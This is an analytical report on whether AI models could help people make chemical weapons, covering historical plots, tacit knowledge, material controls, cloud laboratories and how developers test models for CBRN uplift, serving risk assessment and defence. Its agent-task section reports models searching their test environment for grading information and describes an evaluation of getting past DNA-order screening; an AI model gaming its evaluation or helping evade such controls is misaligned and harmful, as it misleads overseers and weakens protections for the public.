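A plotter usually has to approach other people, such as a seller for chemicals or a specialist for advice. Much of the protection from controls comes from those people, who may refuse or call the police. AI models could reduce how often a plotter has to ask them. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence agency MI6, warned that rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*. AI companies and government testing institutes now treat an AI-enabled chemical attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's October 2026 paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

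Such warnings can mean that models supply explicit knowledge, substitute for tacit knowledge, or make materials easier to get. A person could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

### New poisons on a computer

The best-known early warning was about the design of new chemicals, which is a separate matter. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took an AI model that generates candidate drugs and set it to favour toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within hours it generated thousands of candidates, some of them related to known warfare agents. In a 2026 CTC Sentinel article on the history of terrorists' interest in unconventional weapons, Peter Bergen writes that a Swiss government institute for protection against such weapons had hired the company to investigate the danger.

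The candidates were only predictions. Audrey Kurth Cronin, quoted by Bergen, pointed out at the time that a list of chemicals doesn't show that anyone could make them, or that they would be stable and effective. Drug companies use the same method and find few usable compounds among millions. Long before AI, armies also found that few of the poisons they considered were usable.

The main cases don't suggest that attackers lack ideas for poisons. Press coverage of the Gulf War influenced Aum's choice of agents, Iraq mostly copied foreign methods, and the Islamic State made an agent that armies had used in the First World War. If the chain model had a fifth link for choosing an agent, its value would already be close to 1, so a tool that improved it would add almost nothing.

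The National Academies considered the 2022 study in their assessment two years later. They forecast in Conclusion 2-2 that terrorists are unlikely to turn AI-predicted chemicals into weapons in the near term, meaning about five years. An attacker would still need advanced chemistry, engineering skill and materials, and would have to handle the product safely, which is harder when nobody has studied its properties. The Academies also judged that terrorists were unlikely to use such tools at all, because other highly toxic chemicals were easier to get, few people had access to specialised AI, and precursors were hard to obtain.

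The forecast runs to about 2029, and no public case so far contradicts it. But one of its reasons has weakened. Industrial poisons are still easier to get than a newly invented one, and precursors are still controlled, while access to specialised AI is much less limited than it was. By March 2026 an OPCW working group had described a market of commercial and open-source tools for planning chemical synthesis, some of which do little or nothing to verify their users.

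The forecast also covers only new chemicals, so it could prove correct even if AI helped someone make a known agent. The National Academies considered that possibility briefly. They thought language models had modest safeguards, but that the poor quality of information on the web made it unclear whether the models would increase the risk. This part of their assessment has dated most, because it treats a model as a way of retrieving web pages. Current models can also work through a problem with the user and suggest why something went wrong.

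### Knowledge that can be written down

The claim that AI supplies explicit knowledge has the most evidence of the three. Models can find published material, combine it and answer follow-up questions, and safeguards don't always prevent them from doing this for a harmful purpose. In a pilot benchmark that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism described in CTC Sentinel in July 2026, almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity in general.

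The groups whose chemical weapons programmes we know best had access to technical information but still ran into problems it did not solve. Aum obtained production plans from Russia, Iraq's chemists learned from open publications and patents, and the Sydney plotters received directions from Syria. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI in chemistry, describes a similar finding from biology. OpenAI studied how GPT-4 affected experts and students working on biological threats, and found that the information was widely accessible without AI and that laboratory access and expertise were tighter limits.

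But those groups had contacts that most individuals lack. Someone without a controller like the Sydney brothers' might turn to a chatbot. A plotter in India may already have used one. In November 2025, police in Gujarat broke up a plot to make ricin, a plant toxin. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment that the main suspect, a doctor, had used ordinary search engines and at least one AI chatbot to research chemicals and possible suppliers. That plot also had a handler, however, from the Islamic State's affiliate in Afghanistan. Investigators concluded that the doctor had not yet isolated the toxin.

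The Indian case shows that plotters use chatbots, but it is weak evidence about whether chatbots help them. The doctor might have found the same information with a search engine, and the arrest came before anyone could learn whether the plan would have worked. More than 40 ricin plots and incidents have come to light worldwide since the late 1970s, and none caused mass casualties, so we would expect a single plot involving a chatbot to fail whether chatbots made no difference or a modest one.

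How much AI adds depends on what the user already knows. Suppose know-how, K, is the chance E that a person has the right written information multiplied by the chance T that they have the skill to use it. With invented numbers, a trained chemist with no weapons experience might have E = 0.8 and T = 0.5, so K = 0.4. Perfect information would raise K to 0.5, a gain of a quarter. A novice might have E = 0.2 and T = 0.1, so K = 0.02. Perfect information would raise K to 0.1, which is five times as high but still a quarter of the chemist's K without help.

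The two gains are similar (0.1 for the chemist and 0.08 for the novice), but there are far more novices. If 50 novices tried for every chemist, most of the added successes would come from novices. That would be a serious concern if novices often tried to make warfare agents, but the record suggests that few do, because most attackers take the simplest path available. In a weakest-link version of the example, perfect information would help neither person, because skill is the lower of the two values for both.

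AI may also change how many people attempt an attack. Alexe reports that chat systems can help people with some relevant background combine open information into a coherent plan, and can make them more confident in it. A novice who gains confidence from a mistaken answer is no more likely to succeed, but may still buy materials, injure someone or attract the police.

### Skill that is hard to write down

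The claim that AI can stand in for tacit knowledge is much more contested. An essay from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that models compress years of academic and practical experience into hours of conversation and can guide an inexperienced user through the problems that come up in a technical project. If so, a model offers more help than a better text would, because it responds to what has just gone wrong.

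Brent and McKelvey offer the most developed argument for this view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND. They think analysts overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier, because much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words. One of their cases is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also asked three models from 2024 for help recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the instructions accurate.

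Breivik's bombing in 2011, long before such models existed, suggests that a determined person could already learn difficult practical chemistry without a teacher. It doesn't show how much a model would add. We also know about the case because it succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up are mostly missing from the record. The poliovirus test does concern models, but accurate instructions are explicit knowledge. Whether a person without the relevant skill could follow them is disputed, and settling that would take laboratory trials with people.

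Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite position in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of designers came to work beside them, and then needed years of testing to adapt the method to local conditions.

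She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips that just haven't been written down. Some of it is personal, and the person who has it may not know that it matters. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A model's answers don't supply any of these. Models also make serious errors, and beginners can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

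Her example has limits. Stepnogorsk was an industrial plant growing a living organism, so it may reveal little about someone who wants a small amount of a chemical. Its staff also had only documents until the designers arrived, whereas someone using a model can ask it questions. But the model's only information about the user's laboratory is what the user notices and reports, and noticing the right thing is itself a skill.

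*Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter essay, warns against using biology as a stand-in for chemistry because the two differ in their precursors, supply chains and visible signs of production. If Danzig is right that making chemical agents is closer to following a recipe than making biological agents is, a model could also supply a larger share of the skill needed for chemistry than for biology. But trained chemists would lack less of that skill to begin with, so a lack of materials would be more likely to stop them.

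Chemists are not sure that recipes are enough. Alampara and colleagues call tacit knowledge the most critical of the practical limits on misuse, ahead of equipment and regulated chemicals. Part of this knowledge consists of small lessons that chemists pass on by word of mouth. These are close to Collins's weak type of tacit knowledge, so they are the part that a model could most easily supply. Alampara and colleagues also report that OpenAI had already seen modest improvements in troubleshooting from its Deep Research system, though it fell short of experts.

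Aum is a useful test because its difficulties came from lacking several kinds of skill. An AI model would have spared the cult some of the trouble of recruiting specialists in secret, which is probably the strongest reason to think AI matters more for secret groups than for states. But the model would not have ended the rivalry between the cult's departments or made its leaders take unwelcome results seriously.

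An attack also requires know-how beyond chemistry. The National Academies conclude from the Tokyo attack that a well-funded group able to make a nerve agent may still lack the technology to spread it. An AI model that helped only with production would not remove that obstacle.

### Getting the materials

The claim that AI eases acquisition has the least direct evidence. In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jogalekar (2025) argues that AI weakens the barrier set by restricted materials, making nerve agent attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable". The article cites research on what AI tools can compute, but no case of someone using them to get around controls on materials.

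The idea behind the claim is sound in principle. Knowledge and materials are partly interchangeable, because a person who understands a problem better usually has more ways to solve it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how export controls force a secret programme to piece together supplies that may not work well together, and how the extra research this requires exposes gaps in the programme's knowledge. If AI filled those gaps, the same controls would cause less delay.

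Iraq's experience suggests that the effect would be limited. Iraq had a large trained staff, its own factories and no need to hide from police, yet it had not finished replacing imported precursors with its own when the 1991 war began. A small group with a plan for replacing a missing ingredient would still have a lot of work to do, and would have to do it in secret.

The effect would also fall mostly on controls that depend on lists, since criminal law and sellers' suspicions don't. It would be smallest for attackers who misuse industrial chemicals, because they already have poisons within reach and their main obstacles are the guards, checks and colleagues at the places that store them. A chatbot may help someone identify a supplier, as in the Indian plot, but it can't make the supplier send the goods.

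Alampara and colleagues accept that material and logistical hurdles currently reduce the risk, and they stress that controlling the chemical supply chain remains crucial as knowledge becomes easier to get. But they warn that even a small reduction in the technical barrier can multiply what a malicious person is able to do, and they cite a test in which real-world checks on materials failed.

### Laboratories that the user never enters

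The most detailed official assessment is the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a temporary working group that met throughout 2025. The group's 15 members came from 14 countries and included academics and people from the technology and chemical industries. They drew on published reviews and 26 presentations, and agreed on their findings by consensus.

The group says that both know-how and materials have historically limited the illicit production of warfare agents, which takes extensive tacit knowledge as well as precursors, equipment and supplies that are difficult to get. It finds that AI planning tools can now make it easier and faster to work out how to make a chemical. It is more concerned about connecting such tools to automated laboratories, which could affect both limits.

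There are two main kinds of automated laboratory. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers anywhere in the world. The customer sends digital instructions, machines carry them out with little human help, and the customer studies the results. RAND researchers identified 15 organisations offering such services. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one. The two can be combined, so that a remote user sets a goal and the system works towards it.

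These laboratories could replace tacit knowledge because they do the work themselves, whereas a chatbot has to teach a person, who may be clumsy or misunderstand. The OPCW group therefore expects less dependence on human skill, and notes that remote users might include people with little practical experience.

The same arrangement gives the authorities fewer purchases to monitor. Aum and Iraq both had to buy chemicals and equipment, and those purchases were among the clearest signs of what they were doing. A cloud laboratory's customer buys neither, because the laboratory already has them, ordinarily for legitimate reasons. The group concludes that monitoring purchases may give "only a partial picture" in such cases.

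The group says only that this could happen "in principle", and gives no example of anyone using an automated laboratory to make a weapon. Such laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings. According to a review the group cites, their future is hard to predict because of cost, intellectual property and safety, and the security concerns look manageable if people deal with them early.

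All the physical work takes place at the provider's site, so the provider can examine each request, keep a record of it, and refuse to run it or to ship anything. The chain model shows how much these checks can matter. In the invented example from the start, the values were 0.1 for materials, 0.4 for know-how, 0.5 for concealment and 0.5 for delivery, with a product of 0.01. If a laboratory that checks nothing raises materials to 0.5 and know-how to 0.6, the product becomes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, more than seven times as high.

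Now suppose the laboratory checks its orders well enough to cut the chance of staying concealed from 0.5 to 0.05. The product falls to 0.0075, lower than without the laboratory, so a well-informed plotter would go back to the old methods. The checks must push the chance of concealment below about 0.07 to have that effect in this example, which is a demanding standard. Careful providers would then leave the risk roughly where it was, but one careless provider could raise it for everyone, because plotters can choose which provider to use.

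### What conversations reveal

A person who learns chemistry from a chatbot may be easier to notice than one who learns it from books, because the company running the chatbot can look for signs of misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Probably nobody would have noticed if those scientists had used a library instead.

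Detection works only when someone is in a position to observe the preparations. Alexe argues that generative AI leaves the physical obstacles in place but makes early preparation harder to observe, particularly when people use models that run on their own computers. Intelligence agencies have traditionally watched for odd purchases, movements of trained people and suspicious laboratory work. If a plotter can do more of the planning alone, agencies have less to notice at that stage, though the later stages look much the same as before.

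The OPCW group similarly expects signs of misuse to appear increasingly in how people use software. Examples include requests about listed or highly toxic chemicals without a legitimate purpose, repeated requests that become more dangerous, and attempts to hide who is asking. Many chemists and toxicologists have good reasons to ask about poisons, so these signs will produce false alarms, as reports of suspicious purchases do. The group also expects some misuse to be accidental, when people lack expertise or rely too heavily on the software's output.

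AI may also help inspectors. According to the group, it could search governments' declarations for inconsistencies and help identify chemicals for which laboratories have no reference sample. Searching declarations would be useful where a government has made a false one and left traces in its paperwork. It would have helped less in Syria, where inspectors already doubted the declaration but lacked access.

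### What is possible and what is likely

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that such scenarios receive too much attention. They point out that Russia is using the toxic chemical chloropicrin in Ukraine while hypothetical AI-enabled biological weapons dominate the headlines. The United States has also lost many of the committees, annual reports and specialists that connected technical knowledge with policy. In their view, leaders who prioritize the potential of new technology over current trends risk being unprepared for an actual attack.

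The incident record supports them on current trends, since every attack that START recorded from 2021 to 2024 was in Ukraine or Russia. It is less useful for judging AI, because few of those attackers could have had a capable model for long. A record that ends in 2024 would look much the same whether AI was about to have a large effect or none.

Bergen agrees that past fears were exaggerated and partly blames them for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but thinks AI and gene editing may make this warning different. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Bergen's examples are mostly biological, and include viruses that scientists designed with AI and tests in which models beat virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. On chemical weapons, Bergen mainly cites the 2022 study, along with Cronin's reservations about it.

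Terrorists' actual use of AI looks more ordinary. Bergen describes a study by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not for unconventional weapons. Islamic State members had trained them in person to use it, even though AI is supposed to replace teachers.

Those interviews also suggest that AI makes conventional attacks easier. Attackers choose among weapons partly by comparing how hard they are to use, so if AI lowers every obstacle by the same proportion, their preferences may not change. AI would then make a determined chemical attacker more likely to succeed without drawing many others away from guns and explosives. The risk would depend more on how many people specifically want chemical weapons than on how many can use a chatbot.

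## Choose what to test in an AI model

Interviews with former fighters show how terrorists have used AI so far, but not how a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, so companies and researchers test the models themselves. The right test depends on whether the claim is that AI supplies written knowledge, tacit skill or easier access to materials. Most published tests address only written knowledge, and many of the tests that companies use to judge chemical risk contain no chemistry.

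### Multiple-choice questions

The standard public test of chemical knowledge is WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 408 four-option multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote them, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the developers left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish. The topics include general chemistry, sourcing, production and use, and the test covers explosives as well as chemical weapons.

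Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives recent scores of 58.6% to 78.2% for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 62.4%. Random guessing would score 25%. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, Beam could answer about half the questions and the best model about 71%.

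Human experts do worse. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites an average of 43.3% for two experts working without reference material, which means they knew about a quarter of the answers, allowing for lucky guesses. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a specialist in one branch of chemistry has no reason to remember the details of another, and an attacker could look them up.

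All 18 models that Shanghai AI Lab tested beat the experts, including two small ones that scored about 53%. The best score was 79.4% in mid-2025, slightly above the best in Reflection AI's comparison more than a year later. The two teams tested different models with different software, so the one-point difference isn't meaningful. But the top scores have stayed flat while models have improved at most other things, which suggests that the test can measure little further improvement.

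A high score shows that a model has knowledge, but not that it could help anyone make or use a weapon. Reflection AI's testers used software that compared the probabilities a model gave to the letters A to D and took the most probable letter as its answer. The model wrote nothing, could not refuse, and never had to combine facts into a plan or respond to a user who had made a mistake. Reflection AI cautions that higher accuracy alone does not demonstrate an operational ability with chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo had production plans, which is more than a model needs to pass this test, and its plant still leaked.

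WMDP-Chem is therefore most useful when a model does badly. A model that scored near 25% would probably be a poor source of chemical knowledge, and its developer could skip more expensive tests, but few current models would score that low. The sourcing questions don't make it a test of acquisition either, because both teams report a single total for all topics, and knowing facts about supply is different from obtaining materials.

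### Answers that experts grade

Open-ended questions are harder, because the model has to produce an answer instead of recognising one. Experts, or other AI models following experts' instructions, grade the answers. Such tests can show whether a model explains a subject correctly and completely, so they are better evidence than multiple-choice tests for the claim about written knowledge.

The most relevant chemical result comes from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 study by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Specialists compared a pre-release model's instruction with that of a PhD holder experienced in teaching non-experts. They rated the model's instruction as equal or better in 69% of the chemical conversations. The researchers had set 10% as the level for concern.

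They also checked automatically for practical instructions by searching for words from a list of instructional terms and a list of scientific terms. This check flagged 97.8% of the chemical work and at least 96% in each of the other three CBRN domains. Because it flags nearly everything, it can't distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one.

Experts' grades have a different weakness, because a beginner may not know how to use an answer that an expert rates highly. In the same study, for example, people who received this expert-level instruction did not write technically better chemical plans than people who had only a search engine.

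### Troubleshooting tests

Companies try to measure tacit knowledge mainly through troubleshooting questions, which describe something that has gone wrong in a laboratory and ask for the cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) explains that the company tests this because it believes learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for novices who want to cause severe harm. OpenAI uses four tests, all biological.

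| Test | Questions | Score | Score if every refusal counts as correct | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology laboratory problems | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The model passed three of the four thresholds, but it passed the one for tacit knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. It got 38 of the 60 questions right and refused 16, so it would have needed to know the answers to 10 of those 16 to reach the threshold of 48. It probably did, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but nobody can be sure from the published figures. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by using a version of the model without refusal training, as OpenAI did for some of its tests of more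 advanced abilities.

OpenAI looked for questions that the internet couldn't answer. Some require knowing people in the field, and others have answers known only to those who have tried the procedure. But graders need a written answer to check each response against, so someone has already made that piece of tacit knowledge explicit. The tests therefore measure only what Collins calls weak tacit knowledge, not manual skill or skill that belongs to a team.

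Another difficulty in chemistry is "hidden variables", which Alampara and colleagues describe as conditions that affect an experiment although nobody controls for them or knows that they matter. One example is seasonal changes in a laboratory's air, which chemists mention only in private, if at all. Test writers can't ask about conditions no one has noticed, so a model that passes may still fail to help when an experiment goes wrong for an unrecorded reason.

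### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a computer for running programs, and works through several steps without help. Reflection AI used two agent tasks for biology, each with ten problems. In one, models had to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could reassemble, and Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts. The other was about getting past the software that screens DNA orders. Beam's average score was 27.9%, and the best model's was 46.2%.

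Of the tests here, the screening task comes closest to measuring whether AI weakens a control on materials, but it involved no real order. Reflection AI notes that a good score wouldn't prove that a company would accept the order or that the rest of the plan would work. The task also had only ten problems, too few to show much about performance on others.

Reflection AI describes no agent task in chemistry, and OpenAI lists none for chemical risk. This is a gap, because the OPCW's working group was most worried about planning software connected to automated laboratories. A chemical agent task could use harmless products to test whether a model can plan work, send instructions to a simulated laboratory and correct its own errors. It would help test the claim that machines can replace a user's skill, but would reveal little about a person working alone at a bench.

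Testers also have to check whether an agent is responding to the task or to the grading. Reflection AI found that Beam and some other models searched their test environment for information about how they would be graded. The models found nothing useful, but a score earned with such information would not have measured the ability being tested.

### Comparing people with and without a model

None of the tests so far measures uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's chance of success. Measuring it requires testing people with and without the model.

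Ian Stewart took a step towards this in a 2024 framework for assessing how language models might assist CBRN production. The Amazon researchers describe it as a structured way to evaluate a model's help at each stage of production, but not a randomised trial. Evaluating each stage can show where a model is useful, but without a comparison group that lacks the model, it can't show how much of that help people could have got from a search engine.

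The 2026 framework adds the people. For chemistry, the researchers recruited 137 volunteers who had passed at least one college-level course in the subject but had not finished a degree in it. Each received a fictional attacker's biography and a limited budget, with the agent and target already chosen. They had six hours to write a plan that covered acquisition, production, delivery and avoiding detection. The researchers divided them into three groups:

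- 47 people used only a search engine and then left.
- 45 people used the model from the start.
- 45 people used a search engine on the first day, then had four hours on a second day to improve their plans with the model.

This design tests whether the model helps people create a plan, by comparing those who started with the model to the 92 who started without it. It also tests whether the model helps people revise a plan, by comparing the third group's two versions. Each plan's scores combined four to six ratings by technical and security specialists, who didn't know which plans involved the model.

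Uplift counts as "material" only if a score improves by a statistically significant amount, after a correction for looking at many scores at once, and by at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions must hold for creating plans and for revising them. Of the four domains, only radiological weapons met these conditions, and Amazon then changed the model and retested it until it no longer did. In chemistry, using the model brought no technical gain, but it improved the operational side of revised plans (practical arrangements and avoiding the police) by an amount close to the threshold.

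That last result could matter for the dispute over materials and know-how, because it suggests that a model might help a chemical plot more with practical planning than with chemistry. But the revising group had four extra hours, and nobody revised a plan without the model. The security specialists gave the revised plans a 28% average chance of delivering the agent, compared with 17% for plans written with the model from the start. Both groups had used the model, so the extra time probably explains part of the difference. A fourth group that came back for a second day with only a search engine would have shown how much of the gain came from extra time alone.

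The lack of technical uplift is informative but limited. With groups of 45 and 92 people, a single comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). Correcting for multiple scores makes smaller effects even harder to detect. The rule would also miss a model that greatly helped people revise plans but not create them, even though a real attacker might already have been planning for months.

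### Whom the comparison leaves out

The researchers excluded anyone with a completed chemistry degree. They argue that these people can already plan an attack without a model, and that including them would inflate the measured effect by mixing existing skill with the model's help. The second argument is weak. If trained chemists are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, both groups have the same skill on average, so the difference between them is still the model's contribution.

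Excluding chemists also excludes the sub-experts, who matter most to this debate. Aum's scientists would not have qualified for the study. Finding no difference among people with one or two courses doesn't show how much the model would help someone who already understands most of its answers.

The study also can't show whether a model changes what people attempt, because the researchers chose the agent. A chatbot could steer real attackers towards an easier poison, or towards a harder one that they wrongly believe they can make.

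### When the plan is only on paper

No one can carry out these plans to check them, so the experts' scores are forecasts. The Amazon researchers compared the forecasts with the incident record. Among 387 chemical plots in POICN with an apparent intent to release an agent, 214 (55%) led to use and 11 (3%) caused at least 100 casualties. The experts gave the model-assisted chemical plans an average 11% chance of delivery, well below the 55% in the record, and an 11% chance of mass casualties, well above the 3% in the record.

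Neither comparison is very informative. Most POICN plots used easier methods than the one in the study's scenario, and the database omits an unknown number of failures, so 55% is a poor baseline for a mass-casualty plan. The technical experts' two figures also imply that almost every successful delivery would cause at least 100 casualties, while only 11 of the 214 uses in POICN (5%) did. The assigned scenario may have been much deadlier than a typical attack, or the experts may have been pessimistic. The 3% threshold doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't compare people who had the model with people who lacked it.

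Studies in biology suggest that written tests may overstate how much AI helps with laboratory work. In a 2026 study by Arora and colleagues, cited in the Amazon researchers' review, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without it. The review also cites a trial by Hong and colleagues of 153 novices in a real laboratory, where AI gave no significant gain on the main measure but a modest benefit at intermediate steps. The tasks and models differed, but we would expect this contrast if AI improves the written part of the work most.

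When almost everyone in a small trial fails, one person's score can also dominate a group's total. Reflection AI gave ten novices Beam and ten others another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and asked them to write a plan for a difficult biological project. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

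The study had no group without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift directly. But nobody can score below zero, so the Beam group's average of 0.4 means that average uplift among those ten people was at most 0.4, which is almost no uplift. If a model greatly helped one novice in ten, a sample of ten would include no such novice 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A company that wants to rule out rare successes needs to test far more people, because one success may be enough for an attack.

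### How much of the evidence concerns chemistry

The Amazon researchers list ten earlier uplift studies, nine of them wholly or mainly biological. The tenth, which Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts, covered a mix of CBRN topics and found no significant uplift. The companies' own risk ratings have a similar imbalance.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry as a single category, meaning that the model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. All ten tests it lists for this category are biological. OpenAI says it prioritizes biology because biological threats could be more severe, and that it treats the biological results as indicators for both fields.

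Anthropic also rates chemical and biological weapons capabilities together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a virology test among its evaluations for "CB-1", the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities too. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 provides limited uplift, again in one statement about both kinds of weapon.

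The evidence on Google is older. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed. The paper uses STREAM, a reporting standard that covers tests of chemical and biological risk under one label, "ChemBio". STREAM's developers had found that no company's report met all of the standard's criteria.

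Reflection AI gives chemistry its own rating, "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models. But its section on biological weapons contains eight evaluations, including the trial with novices, while its section on chemical weapons describes only one, WMDP-Chem, and cites an outside assessment.

Using biological tests to judge a model's chemical risk is defensible when the biological results are alarming. If a company already applies its strictest precautions to both, a separate chemical test might not change anything it does. But a reassuring biological result is not evidence that a model is safe in chemistry. If Danzig was right that chemistry is closer to following a recipe, a model might become dangerous in chemistry while its biological scores still looked safe.

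There are signs that a model's results in biology and chemistry can differ. In the Amazon study, experts rated 69% of the chemical conversations at expert level but only 19% of the biological ones. Refusal rates differ too. Shanghai AI Lab ran two sets of harmful requests on 21 model versions. On one set, every version refused less often in chemistry than in biology, and GPT-4o refused 93% of the biology requests but only 10% of the chemistry ones. On the other, 18 of the 21 refused more often in chemistry. These rates don't show which subject is better protected, because they depend on how the testers wrote the requests, but on both sets the biology results were a poor guide to the chemistry results.

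Combining unlike measures into one score also hides information readers need. Shanghai AI Lab's early-warning threshold for chemistry is based on the average of five numbers: the error rates on three knowledge tests and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. A higher average is meant to indicate a safer model, and the threshold is 51.3%. A model that answered every knowledge question correctly and refused every harmful request would score 40%, so it would count as unsafe. The lab calls the threshold preliminary. Reporting the five numbers separately would have avoided the problem.

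### Acquisition and hands-on skill

No published test described here measures whether a model helps someone obtain chemicals. The closest is the Amazon study's grading of acquisition plans. Specialists estimated whether each plan would work and whether the police would stop it at that stage. They judged each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, as the chain model does. This makes the grades useful for comparing stages, but a seller might still refuse a buyer whose plan the specialists rated highly.

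Public evidence is lacking for good reasons, since a realistic test would involve trying to buy dangerous materials, and its results could show others where controls are weak. Governments may have run such tests in secret. In a safer test, volunteers would get a harmless shopping list that resembles a suspicious one, and experienced sellers would judge their mock enquiries without knowing who had used a model. If sellers accepted the model users' enquiries more often, that would be direct evidence that AI weakens one of the main protections.

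Hands-on skill is easier to test safely, because a harmless procedure can demand the same care as a harmful one. One group of novices would work from a model's advice and another from a search engine, and the researchers would record how many finished, how long they took and how many batches they spoiled. Spoiled batches matter because an attacker who has to buy more materials gives sellers another chance to notice. A third group with a human teacher would show how much more skill a person can pass on than a model can.

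Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 40% with it, researchers need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 5% and 10%, they need more than 400 in each group. Choosing a procedure that a fair number of novices can complete would make the trial cheaper, but the procedure would be less like making a warfare agent.

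Before paying for any of these tests, a developer should ask which result would change its decision. If it already treats a model as dangerous, another knowledge test can only confirm that assumption, but a laboratory trial could show that its precautions are stricter than necessary, or that chemistry needs more precautions than the biology results suggested. A separate chemical test is worth more for a weaker model that a company plans to release with few precautions, because the company has no alarming biological result to make it cautious.

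| Requirement | Test that could inform it | Comparison group | What a null result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Sellers judge mock enquiries for harmless goods; specialists grade acquisition plans | Similar people with a search engine | The model adds little to planning a purchase; it could still help someone find a substitute |
| Written know-how | Experts grade technical plans without knowing who used a model | Similar people with a search engine and the same amount of time | The web already supplies the information, or the task was too hard for both groups |
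| Tacit skill | Volunteers carry out a harmless laboratory procedure | One group with a search engine, another with a human teacher | The model did not replace practice in the time allowed; months of use might differ |
| Concealment | Police specialists estimate the chance of detection at each stage | Similar people with a search engine and the same amount of time | The model doesn't help people plan more discreetly; the test doesn't cover what the model's provider might notice |
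| Delivery | Experts grade written plans, with the details kept secret | Similar people with a search engine | Little, because nobody can safely check whether the grades are right |

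## Choose which safeguards come first

Even if tests show that a model helps people with one part of a plot more than another, a developer still has to decide how to respond. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, checking who the user is, and monitoring conversations for signs of misuse. A developer can't apply all of these at full strength to every chemistry question, because nearly everyone who asks is doing ordinary work or study. What to guard first depends on how much the model adds to a plot, how clearly a request shows harmful intent, and how much blocking would hinder everyone else.

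### Four kinds of help

The table gives rough judgements based on the cases and tests described so far. Nobody has measured the four kinds of help side by side.

| Kind of help | What a model probably adds | How clearly intent shows | Who pays for broad blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical instruction | Little for chemists, uncertain for novices | Clear for warfare agents, poor for other chemicals | Students, toxicologists, safety staff |
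| Troubleshooting | Possibly the most, especially for secret groups | Poorly | Working chemists |
| Acquisition and concealment | Unknown; no published test measures it directly | Clearly, if the aim is to evade a control | Laboratory buyers, compliance staff |
| Planning an attack | Some, for any weapon | Most clearly | Emergency responders |

Technical instruction is hard to judge by subject, because a student, a toxicologist and a poisoner can all ask how a chemical harms the body. The Convention's Schedules help in part. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, so a request for help making one is more suspicious than a question about chlorine. A rule limited to warfare agents would inconvenience few people, while one covering everything poisonous would also stop a factory's safety officer from finding out what a leak could do.

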